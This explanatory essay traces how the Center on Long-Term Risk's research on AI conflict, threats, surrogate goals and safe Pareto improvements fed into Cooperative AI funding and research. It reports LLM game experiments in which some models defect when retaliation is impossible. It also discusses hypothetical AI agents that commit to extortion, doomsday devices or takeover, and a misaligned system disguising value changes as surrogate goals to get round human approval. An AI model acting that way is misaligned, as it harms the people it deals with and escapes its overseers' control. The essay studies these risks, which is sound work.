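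They give three reasons. Cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, and if many people become better at it, those benefits will often outweigh the harm to outsiders. Gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, just as two chess players who train equally hard keep roughly the same chance of winning. And larger cooperative groups seem to have done better than smaller, parasitic ones, both in evolution and in the growth of human societies from tribes to states. The third argument is suggestive, but a trend towards larger groups is weak evidence about welfare, since a large state can be cruel to its own people.

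The chess comparison works best when coercion only moves wealth from one party to another. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is weaker for destructive abilities. For those, they rely on deterrence and point out that nuclear weapons have made leaders more careful instead of bringing more destruction. But nuclear weapons are a single case with a short history. Even if the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year since the Soviet Union's first test in 1949, the world would have had about a 46% chance of avoiding one so far.

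Clifton worries that research on commitment could make threats more common and more effective. In the agenda's threat game, if the target gives in, it loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Without commitment, the target has no reason to believe the threat, because carrying it out would hurt the threatener too. Once the threatener can commit, it gains on average from making the threat whenever the target is more than about 29% likely to give in. At 30%, the threatener expects to gain 0.1, while the two together expect to lose 8.4.

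Giving the target the same ability doesn't necessarily cancel this out. If the target visibly commits to refusing before any threat, the threatener does best to leave it alone. If both commit without knowing what the other has done, they lose a combined 12. Unlike in the chess example, the outcome depends on the order of events and what each side can see. Clifton adds that perfect commitment and disclosure could in principle remove some causes of conflict, but small improvements on the way there make conflict worse.

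This is a good objection to improving every kind of commitment at once, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis, which is about gains across all cooperative abilities. The two sides also suggest similar solutions. Dafoe and colleagues think that joint commitments, such as contracts, may favour cooperation more than commitments one party makes alone. Clifton notes that the law enforces many contracts but typically doesn't let people ask to be jailed for failing to carry out a threat. CAIF has since adopted a policy of advancing the safer abilities first.

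It is hard to tell in advance which abilities those are. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and don't themselves change the payoffs, probably favours cooperation, because agents can ignore messages that don't help them. The Battle of the Sexes results are a reason for caution, since the language models did worse when they could exchange messages, even though they could have ignored them. Dafoe and colleagues also propose test environments for measuring how coercive AI agents are. Researchers could give some agents only joint contracts and others the power to bind themselves to threats, then compare the losses, including those to outsiders.

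### Can the problem wait for more capable AI?

More capable AI systems may have ways to cooperate that people lack. Clifton describes two agents that each let the other inspect a copy of them. The copies would report back only what the agents need to reach a bargain, so neither agent would have to reveal its other weaknesses. The agents might also build a system together whose only goal is to carry out their treaty. If future AI can do this, researchers today might do better to focus on alignment and leave bargaining for later.

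The Center on Long-Term Risk overview gives another reason not to wait, besides the risks that alignment fails early and that the first aligned systems lock in bad ways of bargaining. The plan to wait assumes that developers will build modest, obedient systems first and use them to align stronger ones. If developers can skip straight to a very capable system, competition may push them to do so, and humans would have to do most of the thinking themselves. Clifton also argues that knowing the limits of cooperation would help people plan now, for example by showing how much a world with several powerful AI systems would lose to failed bargains.

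In the later essay, Clifton adds that AI systems might be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can inspect each other or design trustworthy successors. Even when they can, an agent that stops to make itself more transparent may fall behind a rival that doesn't. Some agents may be so complex that the only way to learn how willing they are to fight is to run resource-intensive simulations of them. Better inspection also doesn't rule out incompatible commitments, because agents may have to commit before they know what others will do. Clifton suggests that they could agree to bargain again if their first commitments clash. This would help, but they would still need compatible rules for the new round.

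So far, newer models have not been reliably more cooperative. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over several generations. Within a generation, larger models seemed to cooperate more. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and its larger models about 70%. However, the larger models played only against fixed strategies, while the Haiku models also played against other language models, so the difference in opponents may explain part of the gap.

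Models with high average cooperation rates can also behave quite differently. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in most rounds of a ten-round game but never in the last, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Affonso can't tell whether Claude values cooperation for its own sake or just doesn't apply the usual reasoning about final rounds. Models that cooperated more in the Prisoner's Dilemma didn't demand less when bargaining, so these cooperation rates are a poor guide to the conflicts that worry Clifton.

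Aharon and colleagues tested the effects of model size and reasoning separately. Giving OpenAI's open-weight models more reasoning didn't help them match other players' choices, and sometimes made them worse at it. The larger model often wrote a long justification and then picked the first item on a randomly ordered list. Size helped in a bargaining game in which two players had to agree who would get each of several disks, and both were penalised for disagreeing. When a model with 120 billion parameters replaced one with 20 billion, the average payoff to its human partner rose from 18.8 to 32.0, while the model's own payoff stayed at about 28.5.

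This is some evidence that more capable models can be better partners, which favours waiting. But those games had no threats or binding commitments, and the human choices came from earlier recordings, so nobody could respond to a generous model by demanding more. To find out whether the problem will go away without intervention, researchers would need to test successive generations of models against the same opponents in unequal bargaining games that allow threats. They would also need to track whether models learn to verify each other's commitments before they learn to make dangerous ones.

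## How Clifton's ideas entered Cooperative AI

Since 2021 the two programmes have come to share a funder, several researchers and some projects. Grants, job moves and co-authored papers are better evidence of Clifton's influence on the field than similar ideas, which are weak evidence because he and Dafoe's group started from the same theory.

### Money and people

The $15 million behind the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) came from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit. It became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Polaris Ventures*, and is now Macroscopic Ventures. In a statement on CAIF's 2021 website, the funder said that it supported research on improving the quality of life of future generations and shared CAIF's aim of making advanced AI more cooperative for the benefit of humanity. The statement didn't mention conflict,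 threats or suffering.

The same funder supports CLR, whose *About us* page lists Macroscopic among its institutional donors. The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* lists reducing existential risks from conflict as one of the funder's focuses, with cooperative AI as an example of how to do it. But that entry dates from 2026, so it doesn't show why the funder gave the money in 2021, and sharing a donor doesn't show that CLR shaped CAIF's research.

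CAIF's five prospective trustees in 2021 were Dafoe, Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, and Ruairi Donnelly. Clifton joined the board later. CAIF now lists him as a trustee alongside Dafoe, Hadfield, Thore Graepel and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador. It gives his job as grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures, the organisation that endowed CAIF.

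### What CAIF funds

CAIF's policy of differential progress favours research that advances cooperative abilities faster than abilities that are equally useful for harm. Both Clifton and Dafoe's group had worried in 2020 that some abilities could serve either purpose, so the policy could have come from either programme.

CAIF's choice of grants says more. The Cooperative AI Foundation listed twelve grants in December 2024, and only one, to a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, had preventing catastrophe as a stated aim. The others included a contest in cooperating with unfamiliar partners and a $500,000 study of how people judge whether one agent is helping or hindering another. Of the five grants that the Cooperative AI Foundation described in July 2025, three deal directly with conflict or its causes:

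- Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, received 639,830 Swedish kronor to develop ways of measuring AI systems' coercive capabilities and to model the risks at different levels of capability.
- The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute received 373,000 kronor to study how interactions between AI agents could threaten international peace and security.
- CLR received £74,344 for a project by Mia Taylor on goals that concern other agents' preferences, such as spite. Taylor wanted to know whether a model is more likely to acquire such a goal during reinforcement learning if its earlier training data contained more behaviour that fits the goal.

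CAIF's grant to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is the clearest case of it funding work on one of Clifton's distinctive concerns. The project is about where harmful preferences come from, whereas Cooperative AI researchers originally took agents' preferences as given. CLR then studied whether agents trained on games of pure conflict become spiteful in other settings. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) described this work as still unpublished.

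The Cooperative AI Foundation's instructions to applicants also moved towards Clifton's priorities. Its *Research Grants 2025* (2025) said that the most important failures of cooperation occur when agents have different objectives. It asked for work that could have very large benefits, such as research on avoiding the most severe kinds of conflict involving AI systems. Its example of an application that was too narrow was coordination between autonomous vehicles, which is close to the problem that opens Dafoe and colleagues' "Open Problems".

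Conflict is less prominent in the fund of up to $10 million that the Cooperative AI Foundation launched in June 2026 with Google DeepMind, the science philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and ARIA, a British government research agency. *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offered grants of up to $300,000 or up to $1 million for work in four areas: building realistic test environments, studying how networks of agents behave and fail, stress-testing the systems that agents use for identity, reputation and commitment, and developing ways to monitor agents already in use. A proposal on threats could probably fit one of these areas, but the call is about large populations of agents with many different owners, whereas Clifton was more concerned with a few very powerful actors.

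### Giving threats a harmless target

Surrogate goals are an example of an idea that spread from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) to the wider field, although Clifton didn't invent them. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work at CLR in 2016. Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post, and Clifton's 2020 agenda has a section on them.

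Suppose an AI system manages a charity's money, and an extortionist threatens to hurt the people the charity helps. The charity could also give the system an equally strong goal of preventing something meaningless, such as anyone carving a certain number into a certain rock. If carving the number is slightly easier than hurting people, the extortionist has reason to threaten that instead. The system may still pay, but nobody gets hurt if it refuses.

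Clifton works through this with the threat game described earlier, adding a representative that acts for the target and has the surrogate goal.

| Outcome | Target's real payoff | Representative's payoff | Threatener's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Representative gives in to either threat | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| Representative refuses, and threatener harms the true goal | −10 | −10 | −2 |
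| Representative refuses, and threatener harms the surrogate | 0 | −10 | −1.9 |

If the representative gives in 30% of the time, the threatener expects to gain 0.1 from threatening the true goal and 0.17 from threatening the surrogate. It therefore threatens the surrogate, and the target's expected loss falls from 8.5 to 1.5. However, threats become slightly more attractive, because the threatener now expects to gain if the representative gives in more than about 27.5% of the time, compared with 28.6% before.

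This depends on the representative taking both threats equally seriously. If it gave in to 30% of threats against the true goal but only 20% of threats against the surrogate, the threatener would expect to lose 0.52 by threatening the surrogate, and would go back to threatening the true goal. The target has a reason to announce a surrogate goal and then ignore threats against it, and a threatener who suspects this won't threaten the surrogate.

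Clifton regards credibility as an obstacle because AI systems are unlikely to have goals that outsiders can easily identify. A system might therefore have to show what it cares about through its actions, which could interfere with its real work. Clifton suggests that cryptography might help. A zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might let a system prove that it has the surrogate goal while hiding how it will respond to a threat.

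The Center on Long-Term Risk has since relaxed the requirement. An agent doesn't have to change what it values, as long as it is credibly just as likely to give in to a harmless threat as to an equally credible real one. If some doubt remains, the target can compensate the threatener by picking a surrogate that the threatener would lose much less by threatening. But if the threatener lost only 1 by harming the surrogate, it would expect to gain from making threats whenever the target was more than about 17% likely to give in.

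An agent might also protect its surrogate goal with a second one, and that one with a third. Clifton points out that each new goal has to be more attractive to threaten than the last, so the agent could concede far more than it would with a single surrogate.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer turned surrogate goals into a more general theory. In their model, people hand a negotiation over to representatives without knowing how the representatives will play. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the situation that leaves everyone at least as well off as before, however the representatives would have played, so nobody has to estimate the probability of a war or a deal. Oesterheld and Conitzer mainly assume that the representatives avoid clearly inferior moves and play games with the same structure in the same way. If harmless threats replace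 real ones without changing that structure, the representatives make the same demands and concessions as before, but a failed negotiation does less harm.

Another example builds on the simulated war that Clifton used to explain Powell's lottery. Two countries bargain as they otherwise would, but agree that if the talks fail, they will run a trusted simulation and accept its result instead of fighting. Because they don't need to agree beforehand on a fair division of the territory, this approach might solve the problem that Stastny and colleagues, including Dafoe and Clifton, found when agents had different standards of fairness.

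According to its *Announcements*, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) made its first major grant, of $500,000, to the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, which Conitzer leads at Carnegie Mellon, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research gave a further $3 million. The lab studies the game theory and decision theory that advanced AI agents would need to cooperate. CAIF describes its purpose as understanding how to avoid "catastrophic cooperation failure between AI systems", which is almost the wording of Clifton's agenda.

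Oesterheld and Conitzer presented a short version of the original paper at a conference in 2021, before the laboratory was operating, so the grant can't have prompted the paper. With the grant, CAIF and its funder backed a researcher who was already developing an idea from CLR. The two programmes are linked here more through Oesterheld, who had worked at CLR, than through Clifton's agenda.

### Would anyone adopt one?

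Each party may not want to adopt a safe Pareto improvement, even though everyone gains if they all adopt the same one. In April 2026 Anthony DiGiovanni set out CLR's research agenda on this problem, which includes an example of two AI systems negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. Each could add a clause saying that if the other has a similar clause and their demands clash, they will both try to take over without using doomsday devices. The resulting conflict would still be terrible, but less so than one with doomsday devices, and neither system would have had to lower its demand.

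Making conflict less harmful could encourage greedier demands, much as insurance can encourage carelessness. An agent that would normally ask for 50% might ask for 60% because it expects any clash to be harmless. If it then meets an agent without the clause, a real conflict is more likely than before. Others may therefore refuse to take part unless they can verify that the agent's demands haven't gone up. Agents might also insist on different safe Pareto improvements, which would recreate the disagreement they were trying to avoid.

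DiGiovanni and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under certain conditions, each agent would prefer to take part. No agent would then end up worse off than if it had given the others everything they demanded. The proof assumes that agents commit at the same time, can check how each other's programs would have behaved in other circumstances, and don't expect agents who refuse the arrangement to bargain harder against those who accept it. CLR is now trying to find out which of these assumptions it can drop.

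Oesterheld has raised a different difficulty. An arrangement can beat the way people would play by default without beating every other strategy they could switch to. An agent clever enough to consider a surrogate goal might also consider refusing all threats. The 2024 result is partly an attempt to close this gap by defining improvements over whatever strategies the agents start with.

More recently, researchers have looked for arrangements that are easier to verify. Nathaniel Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) study "token games", in which players announce moves that have no consequences of their own. The players promise beforehand to act in the real game according to the token game's result. For example, two countries could announce "attack" or "yield" in a token game and then carry out a less destructive version of whatever outcome they reach. Observers can see whether each country keeps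 its promise, so nobody has to inspect a machine's goals. However, a country that dislikes the result still needs a reason to keep its promise.

CLR expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but isn't certain enough of this to consider intervention unnecessary. An early system, or the people in charge of it, could make a crude commitment that rules them out. Developers might also rule them out by accident. For example, they might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, as a precaution. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. CLR suggests allowing an exception for surrogate goals when checking with humans is impossible. The exception would need careful wording, since a misaligned system could try to pass off other changes to its values as surrogate goals.

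CLR has also begun testing whether current language models will make commitments that unwisely rule out these arrangements. Its researchers' informal impression is that models are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even with a lot of background material, though they help with some tasks.

### Conflict as one risk among several

Clifton co-authored *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a long report that CAIF published. Lewis Hammond, CAIF's research director, led the work, and Oesterheld was also among the several dozen co-authors. Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways groups of AI agents can fail. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goals, while conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. Collusion is cooperation that harms others, as when pricing algorithms keep prices high.

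They also name seven risk factors that can lead to these failures:

- information asymmetries, where some agents know things that others don't
- network effects, where a small change spreads through many connected agents
- selection pressures, which may favour undesirable behaviour
- destabilising dynamics, such as feedback loops between agents that adapt to each other
- commitment problems
- emergent agency, where a group of agents develops goals or abilities that its members lack
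- multi-agent security, meaning the new kinds of attack that such systems make possible

Much of Clifton's account of conflict reappears here. Private information and the inability to commit have their own headings, and the discussion of selection pressures covers his concern that competitive training could produce hostile agents. Hammond and colleagues treat coercion and extortion as forms of conflict. In discussing commitment, they share his worry about threats and add that an agent could get stuck with a commitment it made by mistake.

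Most of these points could also have come from Fearon or from Dafoe and colleagues, so the headings alone don't show that Clifton had any influence. His co-authorship is evidence that he did, although we can't tell from it which passages are his. The report also focuses less on conflict than his agenda did. It covers network effects, feedback loops and security, which matter even if nobody makes a threat, and collusion, in which agents cooperate too well.

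### What stayed with CLR

CAIF didn't take up the emphasis on suffering. Its mission is to make advanced AI more cooperative "for the benefit of all", and s-risks don't appear in its mission statement, its 2025 funding guidelines or its 2026 call. Applicants who want to prevent severe conflict can justify their work by its benefits for humanity. CLR still gives its main ethical aim as reducing involuntary suffering, including that of animals and possible artificial minds.

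Those three CAIF texts also leave out acausal reasoning, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about the choices of agents it can't affect. The closest CAIF-funded work is the Carnegie Mellon laboratory's research on decision theory. CLR went further, and in 2025 it summarised its earlier work on an "overseer's manual" for avoiding serious mistakes in acausal trade, which would be an exchange of benefits between agents that never communicate.

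The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* describes CLR's two main research programmes. One is on safe Pareto improvements, where a shortage of researchers is holding up progress. The other is on the "personas" of language models, the characters they take on, and CLR recently decided to concentrate on malevolent ones. This work grew out of research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes malicious much more generally. CLR helped discover the effect and led work on a method that reduces it. The persona research continues Clifton's concern with AI systems that want to do harm, but it is about how training shapes a single model's character rather than how agents bargain with each other.

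Clifton stepped down as CLR's executive director in January 2025 and gave his reasons in *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (Clifton, Taylor and Cook, 2025). Over about a year, he had become convinced that people are "clueless" about whether attempts to reduce s-risks increase or decrease expected suffering. He argued that the effects are so numerous and hard to compare that nobody has good grounds for saying whether they add up to more suffering or less. For example, research on commitment might prevent wars, but it might also make extortion easier.

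The other researchers on CLR's conceptual team, including DiGiovanni, had reached a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. Taylor and Tristan Cook, who took over the leadership, accepted that predicting long-term effects is hard but still thought CLR should continue. DiGiovanni now leads CLR's work on safe Pareto improvements. CLR describes these as unusually robust because they can make conflict less harmful without changing anyone's bargaining power, but some doubts remain about how the research will affect the distant future.

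Clifton moved to Macroscopic, then still called Polaris, to lead its grantmaking on animal welfare and help with its grants on AI. In later comments on the EA Forum, he said he gives some weight to the view that people should set aside effects they have no idea how to evaluate. That leaves mostly near-term effects, and he thinks animal welfare work does best on those. He also thinks there may be reasons other than overall consequences to fight the worst injustices happening now. He still wants people working on s-risks to succeed by their own standards, and he isn't confident that animal welfare work escapes the problem of cluelessness either.
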